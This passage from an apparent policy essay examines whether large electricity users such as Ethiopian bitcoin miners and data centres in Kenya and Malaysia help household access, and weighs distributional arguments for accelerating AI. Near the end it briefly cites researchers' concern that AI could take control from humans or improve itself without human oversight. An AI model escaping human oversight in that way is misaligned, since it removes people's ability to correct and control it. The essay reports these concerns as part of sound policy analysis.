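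Ethiopia had an unusually good reason to want miners' dollars. The Ministry of Water and Energy's *Ethiopian Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) reports that about 25% of the country's generating capacity was idle because it lacked foreign currency for spare parts. A lack of materials was one of the main barriers to connecting homes. Miners' dollars could in principle pay for both the parts and the materials. But the ministry calls it an "open question" whether the miners' power would be better used for exports, household connections or pumping water on farms that now burn diesel.

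Capital Newspaper's *EEP's power export revenue reaches $76.62 million in the first quarter* (2026) reports that EEP earned 31 billion birr in total over the three months. Exports brought in 21% of that revenue from about 9% of the electricity, or roughly 9.6 birr per kWh. The miners' old flat rate was only 5 birr per kWh, at about 160 birr to the dollar.

The gap has probably narrowed. Addis Fortune reports that EEP raised miners' prices by 32% in December 2025 and planned a further increase of over 20% in July 2026, which would bring the rate to about 5 cents, or 8 birr. Capital Newspaper still gave 3.2 cents in September 2026, but this appears to be the old rate. Exports also require transmission lines and neighboring countries willing to buy the power, and the ministry reports that conflicts in the region have delayed power trading.

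Household access to electricity in Ethiopia rose from 44% to 54% over seven years, according to Capital Newspaper, but the level depends heavily on how access is defined. The ministry says that only 22% of people have legal, metered grid connections, although 68% live within 5 km of the grid. Mission 300's *National Energy Compact for the Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* puts 29.3% of households on the grid in January 2025, with another 35.7% relying on off-grid solar power.

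The number of grid customers grew from about 3 million in 2018 to over 5.6 million by mid-2026, according to Ayele and Tesfaye (2026), in *A Cheap Kilowatt-Hour, a Weak Birr, and a Debt Crisis*. They credit higher electricity prices and an effort to expand the grid, and they don't mention miners. A separate state company, Ethiopian Electric Utility, connects homes, so EEP's earnings from mining don't automatically pay for connections. EEP has said that it spends the proceeds on new transmission lines, according to The Deep Dive's *Hydropower To Bitcoin*, but that doesn't confirm how the money was spent.

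Ayele and Tesfaye put the cost of a new connection at $100 to $1,000. At that cost, a tenth of one year's mining revenue, $30 million, would pay for 30,000 to 300,000 connections, compared with the about 325,000 a year that the country has added since 2018.

A reform meant to bring electricity prices closer to costs is raising what Ethiopian households pay. By 2028, most will pay four to six times the 2024 price. A household in the 51 to 100 kWh band paid 0.77 birr per kWh before the reform and will pay 3.66 birr. Miners still pay more than that per kWh, even though homes cost more to supply, so small households don't seem to be subsidizing miners. Ayele and Tesfaye think selling surplus power and attracting large, reliable industrial customers could spare households some of the increases.

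The miners also helped when rain failed in 2026, because EEP could cut their supply. It did so in stages, from 98% of the contracted amount to 23%. In *Ethiopia Cuts Power Supply to Data Mining Firms by 75%, CEO Reveals*, Yaregal (2026) quotes EEP's chief executive, Ashebir Balcha, as refusing to restore their supply "while leaving our people in the dark". EEP has since said that it may end the contracts if the drought gets worse.

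A grid that depends on hydropower benefits from having customers the utility can switch off first when water is low. Bitcoin miners suit this role because they lose little besides income when they stop. An AI data center serving hospitals or banks couldn't easily accept a 77% cut in power, and its owner would probably refuse a contract that allowed one.

EEP had planned to leave the business anyway. The Energy Mag's *Ethiopia Intends to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining Citing Grid Strain* (2025) reports that Balcha ruled out new contracts in August 2025 and called mining a temporary way to earn foreign currency. The industry brings Ethiopia little else. Addis Fortune counts around 25 licensed firms, most with 50 to 100 employees, which suggests 1,250 to 2,500 jobs. Mozal employed about 5,000 people while using a similar amount of electricity.

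### Kenya: a data center nobody has built

In May 2024, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company, announced a $1 billion data center in Kenya that would run on geothermal power from Olkaria, northwest of Nairobi. Two years later, construction had not started, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). President William Ruto said the project would need a third of the country's capacity of about 3,000 MW, and that switching it on would mean cutting power to half the country.

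A $1 billion budget seems far too small for a 1,000 MW AI campus, so Ruto may have been describing later phases. He was also arguing for a $38 billion infrastructure program. But he was right that Kenya had no spare 1,000 MW. A data center could have acted as an anchor customer only for power plants built at the same time.

The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* reports that Microsoft also asked the government to guarantee that it would buy a set amount of computing capacity each year, but Kenya would not promise as much as Microsoft wanted. In the usual anchor arrangement, the company makes a long-term commitment and the country gets a power plant, but here Kenyan taxpayers would have carried part of the risk that the data center had too few customers.

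Microsoft and G42 have not formally canceled the project, but in September *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called it Microsoft's most stalled African project. The households near Olkaria have received nothing from it. *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer plan that would avoid the shortage by staying off the national grid. If built that way, the data centre wouldn't take power from other Kenyans, but it wouldn't supply them or help pay for their grid either.

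Semafor reports that Nxtra, part of the telecommunications company Airtel Africa, started building a smaller, 44 MW data center near Nairobi in September 2025 and expected to finish in 2026. At that size, it would use about 1.5% of Kenya's generating capacity.

### Malaysia: data centers in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has many operating data centers. Nearly all Malaysians already have electricity, so the effect on bills is what matters to households there. Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* (2026) reports that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), supplies 36 operating data centers across Malaysia, with a planned capacity of about 4.5 GW. The data centers may use much less than that today.

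More data centers are coming to Johor. In January 2026, the operator TM Nxera secured 280 MW for a site there that had not yet opened (Chee, 2026, *TM Secures 280 MW Power Supply For Johor Data Centre*). The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie thinks data centers could use 40% of Johor's electricity by 2035 (Baharin, 2026, *Johor's data centres could consume 40% electricity demand by 2035, says WoodMac*). That forecast depends on projects that companies have not finished.

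Malaysia changed its electricity prices fairly early in this expansion. In July 2025, the utility TNB put data centers in a new "ultra-high voltage" class that pays an average of about 60 sen (0.60 ringgit) per kWh. *Data centres in Malaysia to pay 10%–15% more for electricity, analysts say* (Tang, 2025) puts the added cost for a 100 MW site at up to 63 million ringgit a year. A manager at the data center company Equinix told The Star that larger sites now pay a larger share of network costs (*Malaysia data centres battle higher power costs, unclear pricing*, 2025). In December 2025, a deputy minister told the Senate that developers, not consumers, must pay for electricity grid and water supply upgrades (*Ministry rules out domestic water tariff increase to support data centre expansion*, The Vibes, 2025).

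It is harder to tell whether the new prices raise enough money. Newswav's *TNB's RM43 billion grid plan targets data centre growth* describes the utility's 43 billion ringgit investment plan, which also serves other customers. If data centers used all 4.5 GW and each paid the full increase, they would contribute an extra 2.8 billion ringgit a year. If the plan's annual cost were 12% of its construction price, the rate used earlier for American utilities, it would come to about 5.2 billion ringgit. The increase would cover a little over half of that, on top of what data centers already paid. If they used half as much power, it would cover about a quarter. The Malaysian rules look better for households than spreading the cost over everyone, but it isn't yet clear that household bills are lower than they would have been without data centers.

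### How the cases compare

| Case | Spare output | Connections to homes | Price paid by the large user | Revenue spent on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALCO, Ghana | Plenty at first | Few for decades | Below what the World Bank thought necessary | No clear link |
| Mozal, Mozambique | Limited by drought | About a third of people by the early 2020s | Disputed; a minister said the proposed rates were below cost | No clear link |
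| Bitcoin miners, Ethiopia | Yes, until the 2026 drought | Growing, but most homes are still off the grid | 3.14 cents per kWh, higher since December 2025 | Promised, but not accounted for |
| Olkaria, Kenya | Too little for the full project | Not tested | No agreement | None; not built |
| Johor, Malaysia | Yes, with new grid investment | Nearly complete | Raised by 10 to 15% in 2025 | Not needed; the test is bills |

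In Ghana, sales to the public fell short even though the dam had spare capacity and a large buyer. This fits the household experiments in Kenya, where the main obstacles were poles, wires and appliances. A contract for a power plant does not pay for any of these unless the deal or the government's budget includes them.

Five cases can't show how often anchor customers help, and large, disputed projects get more attention than a mine that shares its power line with a nearby town. There is also no otherwise identical country without the large customer to compare each of these countries with. Ghana might have connected people faster with a smaller dam, or it might have stayed dependent on diesel for another 20 years.

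The World Bank's evidence on mines is mostly about what they could do for public electricity supply. *The Power of the Mine* (2015) reports that African mining companies spent over $15 billion on electricity in 15 years, and that none of the power they generated for themselves reached national grids. It describes Ghana and Zambia as having the most experience combining mining and public supply. More recently, The Hubstack's *Mining Power Demand in Africa Is Rising* finds that mining companies are paying for both their own plants and grid connections, which gives utilities a chance to keep them as customers.

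None of these cases clearly shows that a large customer's money or power lines connected homes that would otherwise have waited longer for electricity, which would be convincing evidence of success. Ghana comes closest, since the VALCO deal helped finance the lines from which its public grid grew, but most of the gain in access came decades later. Ethiopia's connections rose while miners were paying EEP, but the rise began before miners arrived in large numbers.

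A data center contract could explicitly link the site's power use to household connections. If the operator of a 100 MW site running all year paid an extra half a cent per kWh into a fund for these connections, it would raise about $4.4 million a year. At Ethiopia's costs, that would connect between 4,400 and 44,000 homes a year, and the utility could publish the number connected.

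## What the evidence implies for arguments to accelerate AI

Someone who wants faster AI can accept that Americans gain little from using more electricity and still argue that the benefits come from what AI does with that electricity. A nurse in Malawi can ask a model running in Virginia a question, and it makes no difference to her where the servers are. This is the best reply to the evidence on saturation thresholds. Testing it requires evidence on who uses AI and how much they gain.

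### Who uses AI

The location of data centers does seem to matter little. The United States accounts for about 45% of data centers' electricity use, but only 33.0% of its working-age people used generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) in the second quarter of 2026. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's estimates, ranks it 21st in the world. Singapore reached 64.3%, and Ireland, France and Norway were close to 50%.

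Income matters much more. Microsoft compares a richer Global North with a poorer Global South. The 2025 figures below come from its January report (Microsoft, 2026), those for the first quarter of 2026 from its May report, and those for the second quarter from 凤凰网.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
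| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, reports the same data and describes the gap as still widening. It is widening in percentage points, but the ratio of AI use in the North to AI use in the South has barely changed. Over the whole period, the share of people using AI grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South.

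Most AI users live in the South because most people do. The South must have about 79% of working-age people, and therefore about 68% of users, for the two regional rates to average out at the worldwide rate of 18.8%. So AI doesn't serve only rich countries. But a group that large has to include China, and many of its AI users are probably well off by world standards. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap widens sharply where income is below $20,000 per person, and that under 10% of people used AI in some of the least developed countries.

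Microsoft estimates AI use in each country from anonymized records of activity on its own products. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft adjusts these records for each country's mix of devices and operating systems and scales the results to allow for phones. These adjustments matter most where few people own a Windows computer, so the estimates for poor countries are probably the least reliable. The measure also counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who uses it all day.

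Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measures the amount of use instead, and finds much larger differences. Its index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so the average working-age person in Singapore used Claude 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. These figures cover only Claude, and other chatbots may have a different mix of customers.

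Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that 1% more GDP per person is associated with 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, people in a country ten times as rich use Claude about five times as much (10^0.7). Anthropic (2026) says that income still explains the pattern of use well, and that use is evening out among American states but remains uneven among countries. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, used the same data to show that income doesn't explain differences in use among middle-income countries. This mildly encouraging result suggests that those countries may not have to get richer before more of their people can use AI.

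The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) attributes the divide to unequal access to the internet, digital skills and electricity. Language is another obstacle. Microsoft found low use in Malawi and Laos even after adjusting for income and internet access.

Users still need electricity where they are, but only a little, since charging a phone every day takes around 5 kWh a year. It is harder to provide a mobile network that stays on, a data plan the user can afford and a service in a language the user reads, and a power plant in Virginia does not supply these.

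### What users gain

At least one good study has measured a benefit from AI to students in a poorer country. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in Benin City, Nigeria, described in the World Bank paper *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. First-year senior secondary students chosen by lottery attended after-school sessions for six weeks, where they practiced English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, under teachers' guidance. The program raised their English scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. By comparison, the Kenyan experiment with household grid connections found no detectable effect on test scores.

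The comparison students got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of more hours with a teacher. Students who were already doing well gained more than the rest. Test scores after six weeks also can't show whether the gain lasts or leads to better jobs. Still, the gain is a benefit to people far from the servers, and it came from a model that OpenAI first released in 2023.

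Economists value free services by estimating consumer surplus, which is what a service is worth to people beyond what they pay for it. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked American adults to choose between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for a payment. Users wanted an average of $98 to give it up for the month, which comes to roughly $97 billion a year for about 82 million users.

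The $98 figure doesn't apply to Nigeria or Kenya. In the Kenyan experiment, the less keen households earned about $12 a month. They would probably give up a chatbot for far less than $98, however useful they found it, because even a small payment would make a large difference to them. Adding up consumer surplus in dollars therefore makes the benefits of AI look more concentrated among rich people than the gains in well-being are.

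Rich countries are also estimated to gain the most economic growth from AI. The IEA worked with the OECD to estimate, task by task, how AI could raise productivity. Most of the extra growth goes to knowledge-intensive services and high-income countries, though poorer economies gain as well. This kind of method is suited to estimating how much time AI saves an accountant, but it would probably miss the value of a malaria vaccine that AI helped discover, which could reach people who have never used a chatbot.

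### Five arguments about who gains

Advocates make at least five different distributional arguments for faster AI:

1. More energy raises welfare. Andreessen makes this argument for the whole world.
2. A bigger grid lowers household bills. OpenAI predicts this for the United States.
3. Demand from data centers makes clean power technology cheaper for everyone. The IEA holds a cautious version.
4. AI services reach poor people. Lehane points to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of free users.
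5. Governments can tax the growth that AI brings and share it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a way to do this in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021).

The energy argument is sound for people who use very little electricity, provided they also get appliances, roads and jobs. It doesn't apply to power plants that supply servers in a rich country, because the people who would gain most from the electricity don't receive it.

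The argument about bills depends on whether the grid has spare capacity and who pays for new equipment. Data centers may have lowered bills slightly before 2025, but they have since raised them in the mid-Atlantic region. The IEA warns that prices can rise when companies build data centers faster than utilities can build power plants and lines. Someone who cares mainly about household bills therefore has a reason to prefer slower growth in demand, at least until construction catches up.

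The argument about technology costs is better, because a cheaper battery helps buyers in Kenya whether or not a data center shares anything with them. Many products get cheaper by a fairly steady percentage each time the total ever made doubles:

new cost = old cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

The cost of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity. Suppose the world has built 3,000 GW of solar power and data center operators pay for another 100 GW that nobody would otherwise have built. That is 0.05 of a doubling, which cuts the cost by about 1%. If manufacturers have made 5 GWh of a new kind of long-lasting battery and data center operators order another 20 GWh, that is 2.3 doublings, which would cut the cost by about 40% at the same rate per doubling.

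Data centers could therefore lower prices most for technologies that are still rare, such as the long-lasting batteries in the record order that the IEA describes. The agency thinks the AI boom could speed up innovation in electricity if spending continues and governments support it. But nobody knows in advance how much a new technology's price will fall as more of it is built, and nuclear plants in the United States became more expensive as utilities built more of them. Much of the money is also going into gas turbines, which are a mature product. A government could get the same price cuts by ordering the batteries itself, so this is more an argument for buying new technology early than for accelerating AI.

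The argument about services is the strongest of the five. The Nigerian trial shows that AI can help students in a poorer country, and about two-thirds of AI users already live in the Global South. But reaching people who don't yet use AI may not require faster development or many more power plants. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use now. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing countries can gain most by adapting cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs, and advises them against building the most advanced models.

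More capable models could still greatly help poor people, most obviously by finding new treatments for the diseases that kill them. Data on today's users can't confirm this or rule it out. Even if models found such treatments, patents, prices and clinics would determine how soon a new drug reached a village in Malawi.

Taxes could in principle share the proceeds of AI. Altman proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year and paying the money to every adult citizen of the United States. His plan would spread the gains widely within one rich country but give nothing to anyone outside it. A small share of the gains could connect many homes in poorer countries to electricity. Rich countries' economies produce very roughly $65 trillion a year. If AI raised that by 1%, then 1% of the gain would be $6.5 billion a year, enough to connect 6.5 million to 65 million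 homes annually at Ethiopia's costs of $100 to $1,000 per connection.

But Altman's argument shows only that AI might be a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, meaning that the winners could pay the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. People in Ethiopia would gain only if a government raised the money and sent it, and rich countries could already afford to connect those homes without AI.

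### Weighing a dollar by who receives it

One common way to set welfare weights, which value a dollar by who receives it, is to assume that well-being rises with the natural logarithm of income, as the HDI does for its income component:

welfare gain = ln((income + gain) / income), or roughly gain / income when the gain is small

With these weights, a dollar is worth 7.5 times as much to a household on $20,000 a year as to one on $150,000.

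Suppose a country has 500 households at each of those incomes, and AI brings them $100,000 a year in total. The table compares giving 90% of the gain to the richer households with giving 90% to the poorer ones. It then adds a $50 increase in each poorer household's electricity bill. A household that uses about 4,500 kWh would pay that much more if its price rose by 1.1 cents per kWh, the estimated effect of data centers through mid-Atlantic capacity prices in early 2026.

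| Case | Each richer household | Each poorer household | Average welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% goes to the richer | +$180 (0.12%) | +$20 (0.10%) | 0.11% |
| 90% goes to the poorer | +$20 (0.01%) | +$180 (0.90%) | 0.46% |
| 90% to the richer, with the bill increase | +$180 (0.12%) | −$30 (−0.15%) | −0.015% |
| 90% to the poorer, with the bill increase | +$20 (0.01%) | +$130 (0.65%) | 0.33% |

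The same $100,000 raises welfare about four times as much when most of it goes to the poorer households. When most of it goes to the richer ones and bills rise, welfare falls slightly, even though the households gain $75,000 a year in total.

That loss is small, and fairly modest changes would turn it into a gain:

| Assumption | In the example | Welfare rises instead if |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain from AI | $100,000 | It is above about $114,000 |
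| Poorer households' share of the gain | 10% | It is above about 13.5% |
| Bill increase for each poorer household | $50 | It is below about $44 |
| Strength of the welfare weights (η) | 1 | It is below about 0.89 |
| People abroad | None counted | More than 60 people on $2,000 a year each get a service worth $5 |

The η in the fourth row is the exponent in a more general formula, which weights each dollar by (reference income / income)^η. If η is 0, every dollar counts equally, and if it is 1, the weights are the logarithmic ones. Higher values favor the poor more strongly. People disagree about the right value partly for moral reasons, so data on electricity bills won't settle it.

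The result also depends on who receives the bill money. If the richer households own the power plants and receive the extra $50 as profit on top of their $180, the loss almost disappears. It remains if the $180 already includes that profit.

The last row of the table matters most for the argument about AI services. Sixty people on $2,000 a year, each gaining $5, would offset the loss to the whole country of 1,000 households. If useful AI reaches hundreds of millions of poor people, the benefit could easily outweigh higher electricity bills in Virginia. An advocate making a distributional case for AI would do better to prove that it reaches and helps these people than to talk about the grid.

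The formula also helps interpret Anthropic's finding on income and use. Suppose one person has a tenth of another's income and uses AI a fifth as much. If each use is worth the same number of dollars to both, the poorer person gains twice as much relative to income. If the value of each use rises in proportion to income, perhaps because it saves well-paid working time, the poorer person gains only a fifth as much relative to income. Medical advice and tutoring may be closer to the first case and office work to the second, but user counts can't show which case is more common.

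### How much more power faster AI needs

AI companies can improve their models by using more computing or by finding better methods, but only the first clearly requires more electricity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's data on how its models have improved. He thinks better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

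Performing 10^26 operations takes only about as much electricity as a 1 GW campus uses in four days. This assumes that a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kW, including cooling, which are rough figures for recent hardware. At those rates, the work takes about 69 million chip-hours and 97 million kWh.

The rest of a campus's electricity goes to other work, such as serving customers and running experiments. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10^26 operations. But he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to test ideas, generate training data and train models by trial and error.

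Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

research progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing^0.45

Doubling the pace of progress would take 4.7 times as much computing (2^(1/0.45)) or roughly four times as much labor, including work done by AI, if the other stayed the same. The exponents behind these figures are guesses, and AI labor runs on chips, so adding more of it takes electricity too. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, because a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing as well.

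Algorithms and computing are also harder to separate than Kaplan's statement might suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Crediting the whole improvement to the algorithm overlooks the contribution of the extra computing. Davidson suspects the effect is small over the few months in which companies probably measure their progress.

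Efficiency gains haven't reduced total electricity use so far. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025. More people are using AI, and tasks such as generating video or running software agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

Faster AI progress probably does need more power, but not in a fixed proportion. If most progress comes from better algorithms, AI can advance with fewer new power plants and less harm to ratepayers and neighbors, but it will also do less to expand grids or make batteries cheaper. Advocates of acceleration therefore can't easily claim both that progress needs little extra electricity and that the extra electricity is one of its main benefits.

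### Speed and terms

Slowing AI down hurts everyone who would have gained from it sooner. If better AI tutors would reach 10 million more students a year, a one-year delay leaves 10 million students without them, and some will leave school before the tutors arrive. Similarly, if a new drug is delayed by a year, patients who die during that year never get it. People who want to slow AI for the sake of the poor have to count these losses, which may fall most heavily on people with no good alternative to AI, such as those who live far from a doctor.

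Delays in AI progress matter less where the technology is not the obstacle. The Nigerian students used a model that already existed, and other schools could copy the program once they had computers, an internet connection and trained teachers. A more powerful model would not supply these. Ownership, pricing and access rules strongly affect who benefits, and governments and companies can change them without speeding up or slowing down AI progress. Virginia's regulator, for example, ordered data centers to pay directly for the lines and substations that connect them to the grid, without limiting what they compute. An AI company could charge less in poor countries or improve its service in African languages.

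Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show that AI progress can slow while access to AI grows. They want AI companies to shift computing from research on more capable models to other uses, including serving customers. In their illustration, such research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, giving them 2.7 times as much computing. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Whether poor people got much of the extra service would still depend on its price and on their internet access.

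Larsen and Dean want the delay mainly to reduce the risk that AI takes control from humans, and Kaplan worries about AI improving itself without human oversight. Most calls to pace AI rest on dangers like these. Evidence about electricity and chatbot use doesn't show how serious these dangers are, but if they are serious enough, they outweigh any of the gains and losses in the worked example.

The terms set for data centers can affect how fast they are built. A heavy enough tax would stop some from opening, and revenue from paying customers helps fund free services. But a small charge would be unlikely to change a company's decision to build. For example, a charge of half a cent per kWh to pay for household connections in poor countries would cost a 1 GW campus about $44 million a year, while the campus itself costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip.
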